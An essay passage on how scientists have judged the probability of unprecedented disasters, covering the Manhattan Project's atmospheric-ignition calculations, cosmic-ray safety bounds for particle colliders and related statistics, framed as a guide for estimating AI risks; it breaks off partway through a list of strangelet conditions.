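# Judging the probability of unprecedented technological hazards: the first atomic bomb, particle colliders, recombinant DNA and AI

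## What a probability means for something that has never happened

An unprecedented hazard is a possible harm that has never occurred, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. A few times, scientists have had to judge how likely their own work was to cause such a disaster before going ahead with it. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence now face a similar task when they estimate the likelihood of harms that no AI system has caused.

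Three historical cases are the main guide to how scientists have judged the probability of something that has never happened. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes all three in a short history, *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

Between 1942 and 1945 physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether the heat of an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. A few of the project's own scientists did the calculations in secret and found the danger negligible. The project exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945.

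From 1973 to 1975 biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from other species (recombinant DNA) might escape from a laboratory and spread a deadly new disease. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause in certain experiments in 1974. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume under strict guidelines.

In 1999 people began to fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, would create a particle that could consume the Earth. The same fear later arose over the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Physicists chosen by the laboratories judged both machines safe, and both started up.

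None of the feared disasters has happened, but we can't judge how good the scientists' probabilities were until we know what a probability means for an unprecedented event.

### Frequency and degree of belief

The most familiar kind of probability is a frequency, found by counting. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman cited a safety officer's count of solid-fuel rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Even a frequency depends on which cases are counted. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, since many of the failures came in a rocket's first few flights. NASA officials objected that the rockets in the count had carried no crew, and that crewed flight was different. Philosophers call this general difficulty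 the reference class problem. As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), any event belongs to many classes, and its frequency differs from class to class.

An event that has never happened has no meaningful frequency. Richard von Mises defined probability as frequency in an endless series of trials, so he held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. By that standard, nobody could have said anything about the probability that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere.

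When people give a probability for something that has never happened, they mean a degree of belief, or how confident they are given the evidence they have. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, gives the example of someone who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, but it is still sensible to say "50% heads" because the 50% describes the person's ignorance of the result.

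Statements about the bomb can be understood in the same way. Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine. Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination. He was less guarded in the 1970s, when he wrote that ignition "is simply impossible", as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts.

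Air cannot sustain a spreading nuclear reaction, and repeating the Trinity test any number of times would not have changed that. But the physicists could not be sure of this in 1945, because their calculation relied on some quantities nobody had measured. A careful person could therefore have put a small positive probability on ignition, even though it could never happen. That probability would have reflected the limits of what was known in 1945, not a chance in nature. Similarly, in a passage reproduced in the notes *Probability Interpretations*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson says that a proposed scientific law may be quite improbable on present evidence even though its objective chance of being true is 1.

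"Impossible" in a risk assessment is therefore also an expression of somebody's confidence, and a reader can ask what evidence it stands on.

### Estimates, bounds and categories

An estimate is a figure for how probable the harm is. The best-known one for Trinity comes from Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had come out above roughly three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. (Whether any calculation produced that number is doubtful.)

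An upper bound is a weaker claim, that the probability does not exceed a given figure. The physicist Adrian Kent stresses the difference in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Before RHIC started, Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that ten years of running the collider had a chance below 2 in 100 million of quickly destroying the Earth. If the danger were greater, they reasoned, astronomers should have seen certain effects that they had not seen. The risk could still be any lower value, including zero, and Kent notes that on current theory it is exactly zero. Quoting 2 in 100 million as the risk is therefore a mistake. Kent suggests that anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would still go ahead if they knew the true probability was equal to the bound.

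Bounds on a probability depend heavily on the assumptions used to derive them. When careful analysts don't know something, they make a conservative assumption, meaning one that makes the danger look greater. Busza and colleagues, who wrote Brookhaven's own report, derived bounds for RHIC from the fact that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray bombardment. Their bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion, on the least conservative assumptions, to 1 in 100,000, on the most conservative. This 500,000-fold difference came from different assumptions about a hypothetical particle whose properties the physicists did not know.

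Probabilities this small are hard to judge without considering how many people the disaster would kill. Multiplying the probability by that number gives the expected deaths. Kent calculated that, with 6 billion people alive, a probability of 2 in 100 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 comes to 60,000. Because the probabilities here are upper bounds, so are the expected deaths. These figures average over two possible outcomes, the likely one in which no one dies and the one in which everyone does.

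In many risk assessments, the assessor places the hazard in a likelihood category, such as "remote" or "unlikely", instead of giving a number. Engineers often attach frequencies to these categories, but the frequencies differ between scales. On one scale the lowest rank, "extremely remote", means one occurrence in a million events, while on another the same rank means one in 500 million or fewer. The choice of category can also change the hazard's risk rating. In a matrix that US military engineers use, a catastrophic hazard counts as "serious" if its likelihood is "remote" but only as "medium" if it is "improbable".

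### What a clean record can show

If a technology has run n times without a failure, the observed frequency of failure is zero, but the probability may still be above zero. Statisticians use the rule of three to get an upper bound from such a record. At 95% confidence, the probability of failure is at most about 3/n per trial.

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance equals 0.05, or one in twenty, when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger p would make a run without failures even less likely.

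Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, apply the rule to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the absence of reactions does not show that the new agent is as safe. Drug-safety staff also use 3/n to pick a frequency category for some side effects that are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make an effect look more frequent than it is, as one would expect when people use an upper bound as an estimate.

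A record without accidents is usually much too short to support a very low probability. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. With 95% confidence, that record ruled out only probabilities above about 12% (3/24), so it was compatible with both estimates. Supporting the managers' figure from the flight record alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years. Feynman put more weight on the near misses. Hot gas had eroded the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, and the design did not allow for such erosion. He took this as a warning that the probability was not tiny.

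With no trials, the rule excludes no value of p between 0 and 1, because (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every p when n is zero.

Some formulas give a probability even when there is no data. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success, after N successes in a row, at (N + 1)/(N + 2). For N = 0 this is one half, the same answer an assessor gets by reasoning "we have no data, so call it fifty-fifty". The half comes entirely from assuming that, before any evidence, every value of the probability p is equally likely. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how arbitrary such assumptions can be. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than six inches is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no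 reason to prefer any of these assumptions.

Winkler and colleagues show that the starting assumption affects the result more when there is less data. They tried several starting distributions that statisticians regard as neutral. Depending on the distribution, the 95% bound on the contrast agent's risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8% with 167 patients, and from almost zero to 23.8% with 10. They prefer to start from what doctors already know. Using the old agent's record, they got a bound of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%. With no trials, the estimate rests entirely on the starting opinion. Its reliability then depends on the safety argument behind it, meaning the chain of premises and calculations that leads to a low probability, which can contain a mistake.

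The same paper also warns that conservative assumptions can understate a danger. A new blood test had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, became the first child to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the rate of false alarms. Using that bound, the chance that Casey had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of the rate. Pessimism about the test made the danger to the child look smaller, so whether an assumption is conservative depends on which danger is being judged.

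The derivation also assumes that p is the same in every trial, so safe trials of one thing set no bound on the risk of another. Armies had set off enormous numbers of ordinary explosives without igniting the air, but nobody at Los Alamos could conclude from this that the new bomb wouldn't ignite it, because the bomb would be far hotter.

### Why survival does not vindicate the forecast

The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the scientists judged the risk well. Imagine that before Trinity one person put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 and another put it at 3 in a million. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should favour the second by only about 53 to 47 after the safe test, because the first also thought a safe outcome 90% likely. Even if one bomb test, two colliders and a new branch of genetics had each carried a 10% risk, all four would have passed without disaster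 about two times in three. And if the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to count that case against the forecasters.

The Trinity test showed that a bomb of that size does not ignite the air. Because this is a fixed fact of nature, one trial settles it for all bombs of the same kind. A single trial does not settle a risk that depends on chance each time. Feynman pointed out that in Russian roulette, a safe first shot is little comfort for the next. In both cases, a good outcome does not show whether the person who gave the probability beforehand had sound reasons for it. Judging that requires examining the argument they had at the time.

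### The question for AI

Some harms that worry AI researchers would require a capability that no system has yet shown. These harms have never happened, and no system able to cause them has ever run, so there are no trials from which to estimate their frequency. Developers have very long records of safe use, but these come from systems that lack the capability. Even a billion harmless conversations with such systems set no bound on the risk from a later model that has the capability.

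The physicists of 1945 and 1999 also had no trials of their own machines to go on, but they could reason from well-tested theory. AI researchers, as AI Impacts notes, have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, and their theoretical understanding of intelligence is far less developed than nuclear physics. Yet a risk assessment still requires someone to enter a likelihood. What should they enter for a harm that depends on a capability no system has shown, and which of the arguments scientists used before the bomb test, the colliders and the gene experiments could support that entry?

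## Ruling out a disaster by calculation: would an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists of the Manhattan Project had no earlier atomic explosion to learn from, but they knew a good deal about how nuclei react and how hot gases cool. If a bomb set off nuclear reactions in the air, the reactions would release energy while the hot air radiated energy away. The physicists compared the two rates, because the reactions could spread only if they released energy faster than the air lost it.

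### Teller's question

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, met with a small group of theorists at Berkeley. The group included Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The bomb they were planning would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Teller was more interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei. In 1941 Enrico Fermi had suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

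Teller asked one day what a bomb would do to the air if it could ignite deuterium. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form other nuclei and release a lot of energy. Bethe described the scene in a 1991 interview with the science journalist Horgan, who published it in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe recalled that the question "caused great excitement", and Oppenheimer took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

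Compton was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. He was a good person to ask because he was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, which affects how quickly a very hot gas cools. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) cites Compton's memoir for the two men's conclusion that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. The paper dates the trip to the summer of 1942, as Bethe did, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it a year later.

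In Berkeley, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". He thought some of the assumptions in Teller's calculation were unjustified. By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. Teller later had Konopinski study the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

David Hawkins, the project's official historian, summarised these early calculations in 1947. He wrote that at a temperature of 3 million electronvolts (MeV), the reaction in air fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. One MeV is about 12 billion degrees, and 3 MeV was more than 100 times the temperature the physicists expected in a fission bomb.

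By the morning of the Trinity test the idea had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about the possibility that day. He was worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, might fail and make the bomb a dud. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, first thought that the atmosphere had ignited, because the flash was much brighter and longer than he had expected.

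### Energy gained and energy lost

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report of August 1946 usually known as LA-602, gives the fullest version of the argument. Konopinski and Teller wrote it with Cloyd Marvin, and it stayed secret until the 1970s. They wrote it a year after Trinity, so it may not follow the wartime calculations in every detail, but its method and conclusion match those Hawkins described.

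"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that a bomb has already heated some region of air to a very high temperature. For the fire to spread, each new region it reached would have to produce more energy than it lost.

On the side of the gains, they looked for the most dangerous reaction and settled on nitrogen with nitrogen. Oxygen nuclei are much more stable and would yield little energy. The energy that the reaction produces per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

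gain = ½ n ⟨σv⟩ Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a unit of volume, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and Q is the energy one reaction releases. The cross-section σ is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another, so a larger σ means that more collisions end in a reaction. The angle brackets mark an average over the speeds in the hot gas, and the factor of one half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei.

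The heated region loses energy mainly through its electrons. The reactions produce fast nuclei, which share their energy with other nuclei and with electrons. When a hot electron is deflected by a nucleus, it emits X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the region.

The paper also covers the case where the X-rays could not escape. It argues that keeping a large volume that hot would mean filling it with radiation, which would take far more energy than the nitrogen could supply. This case matters because real fireballs are not transparent. Wiescher and Langanke note that Trinity's fireball was opaque 16 milliseconds after the explosion and kept its heat inside.

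The paper defines the safety factor as the losses divided by the gains. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the fire dies out no matter how hot it is at the start.

### Exaggerating the danger

Wiescher and Langanke note that in 1945 nobody had measured the cross-section for two nitrogen nuclei. The energy losses were better understood. During the war, physicists at the University of Notre Dame had used a particle accelerator to study how electrons and X-rays carry energy away, and Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* describes how these experiments supported Compton's estimates.

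Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a stated policy of exaggerating the danger wherever knowledge was lacking, and they made conservative assumptions at several points.

They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. This gives a cross-section of about 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area roughly the size of a large nucleus). In one version of the calculation they kept this value even for slow collisions, although nuclei repel each other electrically and slow ones hardly ever touch. In another they allowed for the repulsion, using the physicist George Gamow's formula.

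"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV, the most energy released by any reaction that could keep the fire going. Two nitrogen nuclei can release more by merging completely, but this is rare, and the energy leaves as gamma rays that don't heat the air nearby.

They also assumed that the reaction's energy first heats other nuclei and only then passes to the electrons. This keeps the electrons cooler than the nuclei, so they radiate away less energy.

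They then checked whether other reactions could make ignition more likely. A bomb over the sea might raise clouds of steam, which would add hydrogen to the air. But a hydrogen nucleus is a smaller target than a nitrogen nucleus, so the cross-section for its reactions could not exceed the 2 barns already assumed. Fast particles from the first reactions might also strike other nitrogen nuclei and cause more reactions. For neutrons and alpha particles, experimenters had measured the cross-section for this over part of the energy range, and it never rose much above an eighth of a barn.

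Even with all this, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was enormous at the temperatures of a real bomb, but it shrank quickly in hotter air, because more of the nuclei move fast enough to overcome their repulsion. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called this "disquieting". Just beyond 10 MeV, or about 120 billion degrees, the safety factor was down to 1.6.

Because the gain is proportional to the cross-section, a factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV means that the fire would sustain itself if the true cross-section were more than 1.6 times the assumed 2 barns, or above about 3.2 barns. Two barns was already a generous guess, but nobody had measured the cross-section, and few people would want to risk the atmosphere on a margin of 1.6. The paper therefore also examines whether any bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV.

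### How much air, and how large a bomb

A small pocket of hot air would go out at once, because the fast particles would escape before passing on their energy. In the calculation, the smallest volume of air that could retain a substantial part of the energy it produced was a sphere 57 metres in radius, containing about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei.

In a gas at a temperature of 10 MeV, the average nucleus carries one and a half times that energy, or 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone in this sphere would take about 6 × 10³² MeV. Completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, close to the energy of the whole Trinity explosion. Heating the sphere would therefore take more than a million Trinity bombs, or the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of uranium, even if all the energy went into the air. In practice, most of a fission bomb's energy would go elsewhere.

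"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" suggests that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous. Teller was already promoting one that would burn deuterium, which he called the Super. Deuterium nuclei have a small electric charge, so electrons passing them radiate little, and less of the bomb's energy would turn into X-rays before it reached the air. But to ignite the atmosphere, the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on each side.

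Even a bomb this large would not have been enough, because a large fireball loses energy in another way. X-rays crossing a wide region of hot air are likely to hit electrons before they escape. In these collisions, known as Compton scattering, an X-ray usually picks up energy from a very hot electron. The electrons then cool faster, and the effect grows with the size of the fire. The paper estimates that the effect would become important once the burning had spread over a distance much shorter than the depth of the atmosphere.

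This partly protects the argument against an error in its least certain number, the cross-section of nitrogen. If the cross-section had been twice the assumed value, the margin at 10 MeV would have vanished, but no bomb of the time could have heated the air to that temperature. Even with a large enough bomb, Compton scattering would still have removed energy from the burning region as it grew.

### The last paragraph

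The abstract of LA-602 states that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the end of the report is less certain. Its treatment of Compton scattering assumed that the burning would advance as a simple flat wave, and it acknowledges a "distant" chance that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage, through the shock to the ground and the radioactivity left in the air. The report concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and has no satisfactory experimental basis.

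Readers have sometimes made the passage sound more alarming than it is. In *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, a 2008 online discussion of the report, one commenter attributes the phrase "distinct possibility" to it. One explanation offered there for the authors' frankness is that they were writing in secret for other scientists, so newspapers could not seize on the admission. Another commenter thought it more likely that they did not fear for their funding, since the military would pay for the work anyway.

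### Where "three in a million" came from

The famous figure of three in a million is hard to connect with these calculations. LA-602 gives rates, temperatures, volumes and ratios, but no probabilities. A safety factor of 60 does not mean a 1-in-60 chance of disaster. To turn the factor into a probability, someone would have to estimate the chance that the cross-section was 60 times too low or that an important reaction was missing from the list. Neither LA-602 nor Hawkins's summary of the wartime work contains such an estimate.

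The figure comes from Pearl Buck's 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Bethe thought that Buck, a novelist with no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. The interview itself is also in some doubt. *Nautilus* points out that many of the words Buck attributed to Compton appear almost verbatim in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, published three years earlier.

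Compton, who is credited with the number, may not have been the best witness to the work that supposedly produced it. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations, let alone Konopinski's better ones, and that the fear was "still spooking in his mind" long after the specialists had dropped it.

Later accounts have changed the number from three in a million to one in three million. Horgan gives the new figure in a note after the interview, and so does The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), an article about the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that AI companies calculate their chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. Three in a million is about 1 in 333,000, so the new figure is nine times smaller. Nobody seems to have noticed the discrepancy, perhaps because there is no calculation to check either figure against.

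### Bethe's certainty and Teller's extrapolation

Bethe objected both to the size of the number and to putting any probability on the event. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities", he wrote in a 1976 reply that Inside Science quotes.

Teller had put it differently in a letter to Fermi on 31 October 1945, three and a half months after Trinity. Answering common questions about the Super, he wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of it igniting the atmosphere, since energy would be no more concentrated in the Super than in a fission bomb. But he thought the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

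Bethe and Teller could both be right, because Bethe was talking about whether the air could ignite and Teller about how strong the evidence was. In July the physicists had to extrapolate from laboratory measurements to conditions that nobody had produced, but by October three atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere.

Teller's way of speaking is more useful to someone who must decide before the first test, because nobody yet has the certainty Bethe had later. It also suggests asking how far any such calculation extends beyond what people have measured.

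Teller's letter should still be read with some caution. He wanted the government to develop the Super, which looked safer by comparison if the Trinity test seemed riskier in hindsight. He was also more confident in the letter than in LA-602, where he joined a request for further work ten months later.

### Checking the argument after Trinity

The next public worry was that a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. In 1946 the United States was planning Operation Crossroads, a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific that would include an underwater explosion, and in March the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the danger. Bridgman won a Nobel Prize that year for his work on high pressures, but he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He objected to the form of the argument, because he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what happens far outside familiar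 conditions. He also wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

Bridgman feared less for the planet than for science. He thought that if the public later learned that physicists had gone ahead on flimsy evidence, the reaction might destroy scientific freedom. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but there is no clear sign that it changed the tests. It may have prompted LA-602, which was written five months later, though no known document connects the two.

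Vice Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, tried to calm the public by ridiculing its fears. In a speech that Wiescher quotes, he promised that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas and drop every ship to the bottom, and he said, "I am not an atomic playboy". The underwater bomb went off that July without igniting the ocean. Water is about a thousand times denser than air, but hydrogen and oxygen nuclei react with each other extremely rarely and release little energy when they do.

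A better answer to Bridgman's kind of doubt came from measurement. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American bomb programme, built a particle accelerator at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to measure how often nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. Alexander Zucker, who did much of the work, later said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the government wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured fusion probability was smaller than the one LA-602 assumed, so the paper's most important guess had indeed overstated the danger.

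Weapon designers found out how hard it is to start fusion on purpose. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the group at Berkeley thought a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium. Igniting it proved very difficult, even though deuterium needs far lower temperatures than nitrogen. By the time the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, its designers knew from experience that fusion needs special arrangements to start. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, which was about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity.

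The question still came back in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air and the oceans. He cited Buck's figure of three in a million as evidence of the danger and wanted someone to repeat the old calculations on modern computers. When Bethe and others replied, Dudley accepted some of their criticisms but proposed new ways a runaway reaction might start, including one between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the sea. The magazine's editor answered that this reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun, and closed the exchange.

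The government took Dudley's letter seriously enough to ask the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, to look at the risk again. In a classified reply, the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, was scathing about Dudley's physics and reported that "extremely conservative calculations" ruled out a runaway reaction in the air or sea, even for unrealistically powerful bombs.

In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a much more general analysis. They worked out what conditions any atmosphere or ocean would have to meet for a nuclear fire to spread through it indefinitely. They covered fires in which the gas is much hotter than the radiation passing through it, as in LA-602's main calculation, and fires in which the two reach similar temperatures. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a fire under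 any circumstances.

Their method also showed how far the Earth is from danger. In seawater, about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. An ocean could burn if the proportion were twenty times higher, one in 300, and if something set it off with the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT, about 400,000 times that of the Tsar Bomba. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs released roughly six times as much energy, though in a less concentrated form, so the low proportion of deuterium in the sea is probably a firmer protection than the energy requirement.

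### What the calculation could and could not settle

The argument that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was strong partly because it rested on well-tested physics. Hawkins wrote that the electrical forces between nuclei, which keep them from fusing, were among the best understood phenomena in modern physics. The argument also left room for error, because at the temperature of a real bomb the physicists could have been wrong by large factors about several quantities at once and still reached the same answer.

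Another, less obvious strength of the argument is its clear threshold, the point at which energy gains equal losses. A critic can say exactly what would have to be different for the air to cross it. Zucker could test the cross-section without knowing what it was for. Dudley's fears could be answered for the same reason, since each depended on a particular reaction with a known energy and ignition temperature. A bare statement that the risk is three in a million gives a critic nothing comparable to test.

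But a calculation covers only the processes its authors think of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller searched for reactions of nitrogen that could feed a fire. Wiescher and Langanke point out another reaction that the three left out, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. This reaction does not spread, so leaving it out did not weaken the argument about ignition. But by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere worldwide.

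A margin does not protect against an omission like that if the missing process is dangerous. Conservative values for nitrogen's cross-section and energy release make the known reaction look worse, but they do not account for a reaction that nobody has listed. American weapon designers learned this in the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when a reaction they had overlooked made the bomb far more powerful than predicted. Bridgman's complaint about the limits of imagination was therefore fair, even though he was wrong about the sea.

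Hawkins seems to have felt the difficulty too. After declaring the atmosphere safe, he conceded that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, because matter can in principle turn into energy. Calculating nitrogen reactions could not exclude that, so he appealed to observation. He wrote that matter throughout the visible universe appears to be stable, which argues against any process that could make a planet explode. He added that exploding stars might provide more evidence once astronomers understood why they exploded.

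## Nature as an earlier experiment: cosmic rays and the safety of particle colliders

Hawkins's appeal to the stars was an early, rough version of an argument that physicists later quantified. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei. They have been hitting planets, stars and one another for billions of years, and the most energetic carry far more energy than the particles in any accelerator. If such collisions could cause a disaster, the natural ones should have done so long ago.

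This partly answers Bridgman's worry about the limits of imagination. LA-602 covered only the reactions it listed, whereas natural collisions include every reaction that can happen, even those nobody has thought of.

### From natural collisions to a probability

The argument has three premises:

1. Nature has already made collisions like the planned ones, in far greater numbers.
2. If such collisions could cause the disaster, some of the natural ones would have done so, and the damage would be visible.
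3. Astronomers see no such damage.

A single collision therefore has only a tiny probability of causing the disaster, and the collider's whole run has a small one.

The arithmetic resembles the rule of three. If each collision causes the disaster with probability p and nature has made N such collisions, the expected number of natural disasters is Np, and the chance of none is about e^(−Np). A collider that makes n collisions has a probability of about np of causing the disaster. The physicists who worked on these cases generally took Np = 1 as the limit, so p is at most 1/N and the collider's risk is at most n/N.

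Kent pointed out in 2015 that this bound is lenient. With Np = 1, the chance of no natural disaster is still 37%, so the clean record is only weak evidence against a risk as large as the stated bound. For 95% confidence, the bound has to be three times as large.

The first premise also requires a way to compare collisions. Total energy is a poor measure. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) remark in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that, by that standard, hitting a baseball would be more dangerous than anything a collider does. The relevant quantity is the energy concentrated in a tiny volume, so the physicists compared nuclei by their energy per nucleon (proton or neutron). At RHIC, two beams of gold nuclei meet head-on, each with 100 billion electronvolts (GeV) per nucleon. When a cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest, most of its energy goes into driving the debris forward,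 so it needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to make an equally violent collision.

### Could a collision destroy the vacuum?

In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used the argument against the most extreme fear. Some physicists had speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state. If so, a violent enough disturbance might tip a tiny region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying all the matter it reached. Triggering this would probably take far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply. But Busza and colleagues found it hard to derive a firm bound from theory alone, because physicists knew too little about forces at very high energies.

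Hut and Rees estimated how many natural collisions had happened near enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us by now. The answer is about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, the bound for the whole ten years is

n/N = (2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

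If only gold will do, the bound is weaker. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a gold-gold collision needs two of them. The number of natural trials therefore drops by a factor of 10¹⁰, to about 10³⁷, and the bound becomes 2 × 10⁻²⁶. (Busza and colleagues seem to have left out a factor in the formula that depends on the mass of the nuclei. Including it would make the bound about 30 times weaker, which hardly matters with so much room to spare.)

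Hut and Rees did not know whether heavy nuclei or single protons were more likely to trigger a decay, so they also counted proton collisions. They concluded that even collisions of 100 million TeV are safe (one TeV is 1,000 GeV). That is about seven million times the LHC's design energy.

The cosmic-ray argument applies unusually well to vacuum decay. The decay would start in the collision itself and spread unaided, so the speed and surroundings of the debris don't matter. The evidence is odd, however, because nobody would be here to notice if the decay had happened.

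### Strangelets at RHIC

By 1999 most of the worry was about strangelets, the hypothetical particles that might consume the Earth. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) suggest in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the alarm may have started with a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek in *Scientific American* that July. Wilczek compared strangelets to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He was also one of the four physicists who wrote Brookhaven's safety report.

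Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays. But identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so when many of them crowd together, some have to take states of high energy. If a few turn into strange quarks, they can take states of lower energy, which might reduce the total energy despite their extra mass. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that such "strange matter" could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Even then, the nuclei around us would survive, because many of their quarks would have to turn into strange quarks at the same moment.

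A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. If its electric charge were negative, it would attract a nearby nucleus, absorb it and release energy. Absorbing the nucleus would make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract the next nucleus. If this continued, the Earth might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would repel other nuclei and gather electrons, remaining in its surroundings like an unusual atom.

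Busza and colleagues list four conditions that would all have to hold before RHIC could be dangerous, with reasons for doubting each:

1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Searches have found no sign of stable strange matter anywhere.
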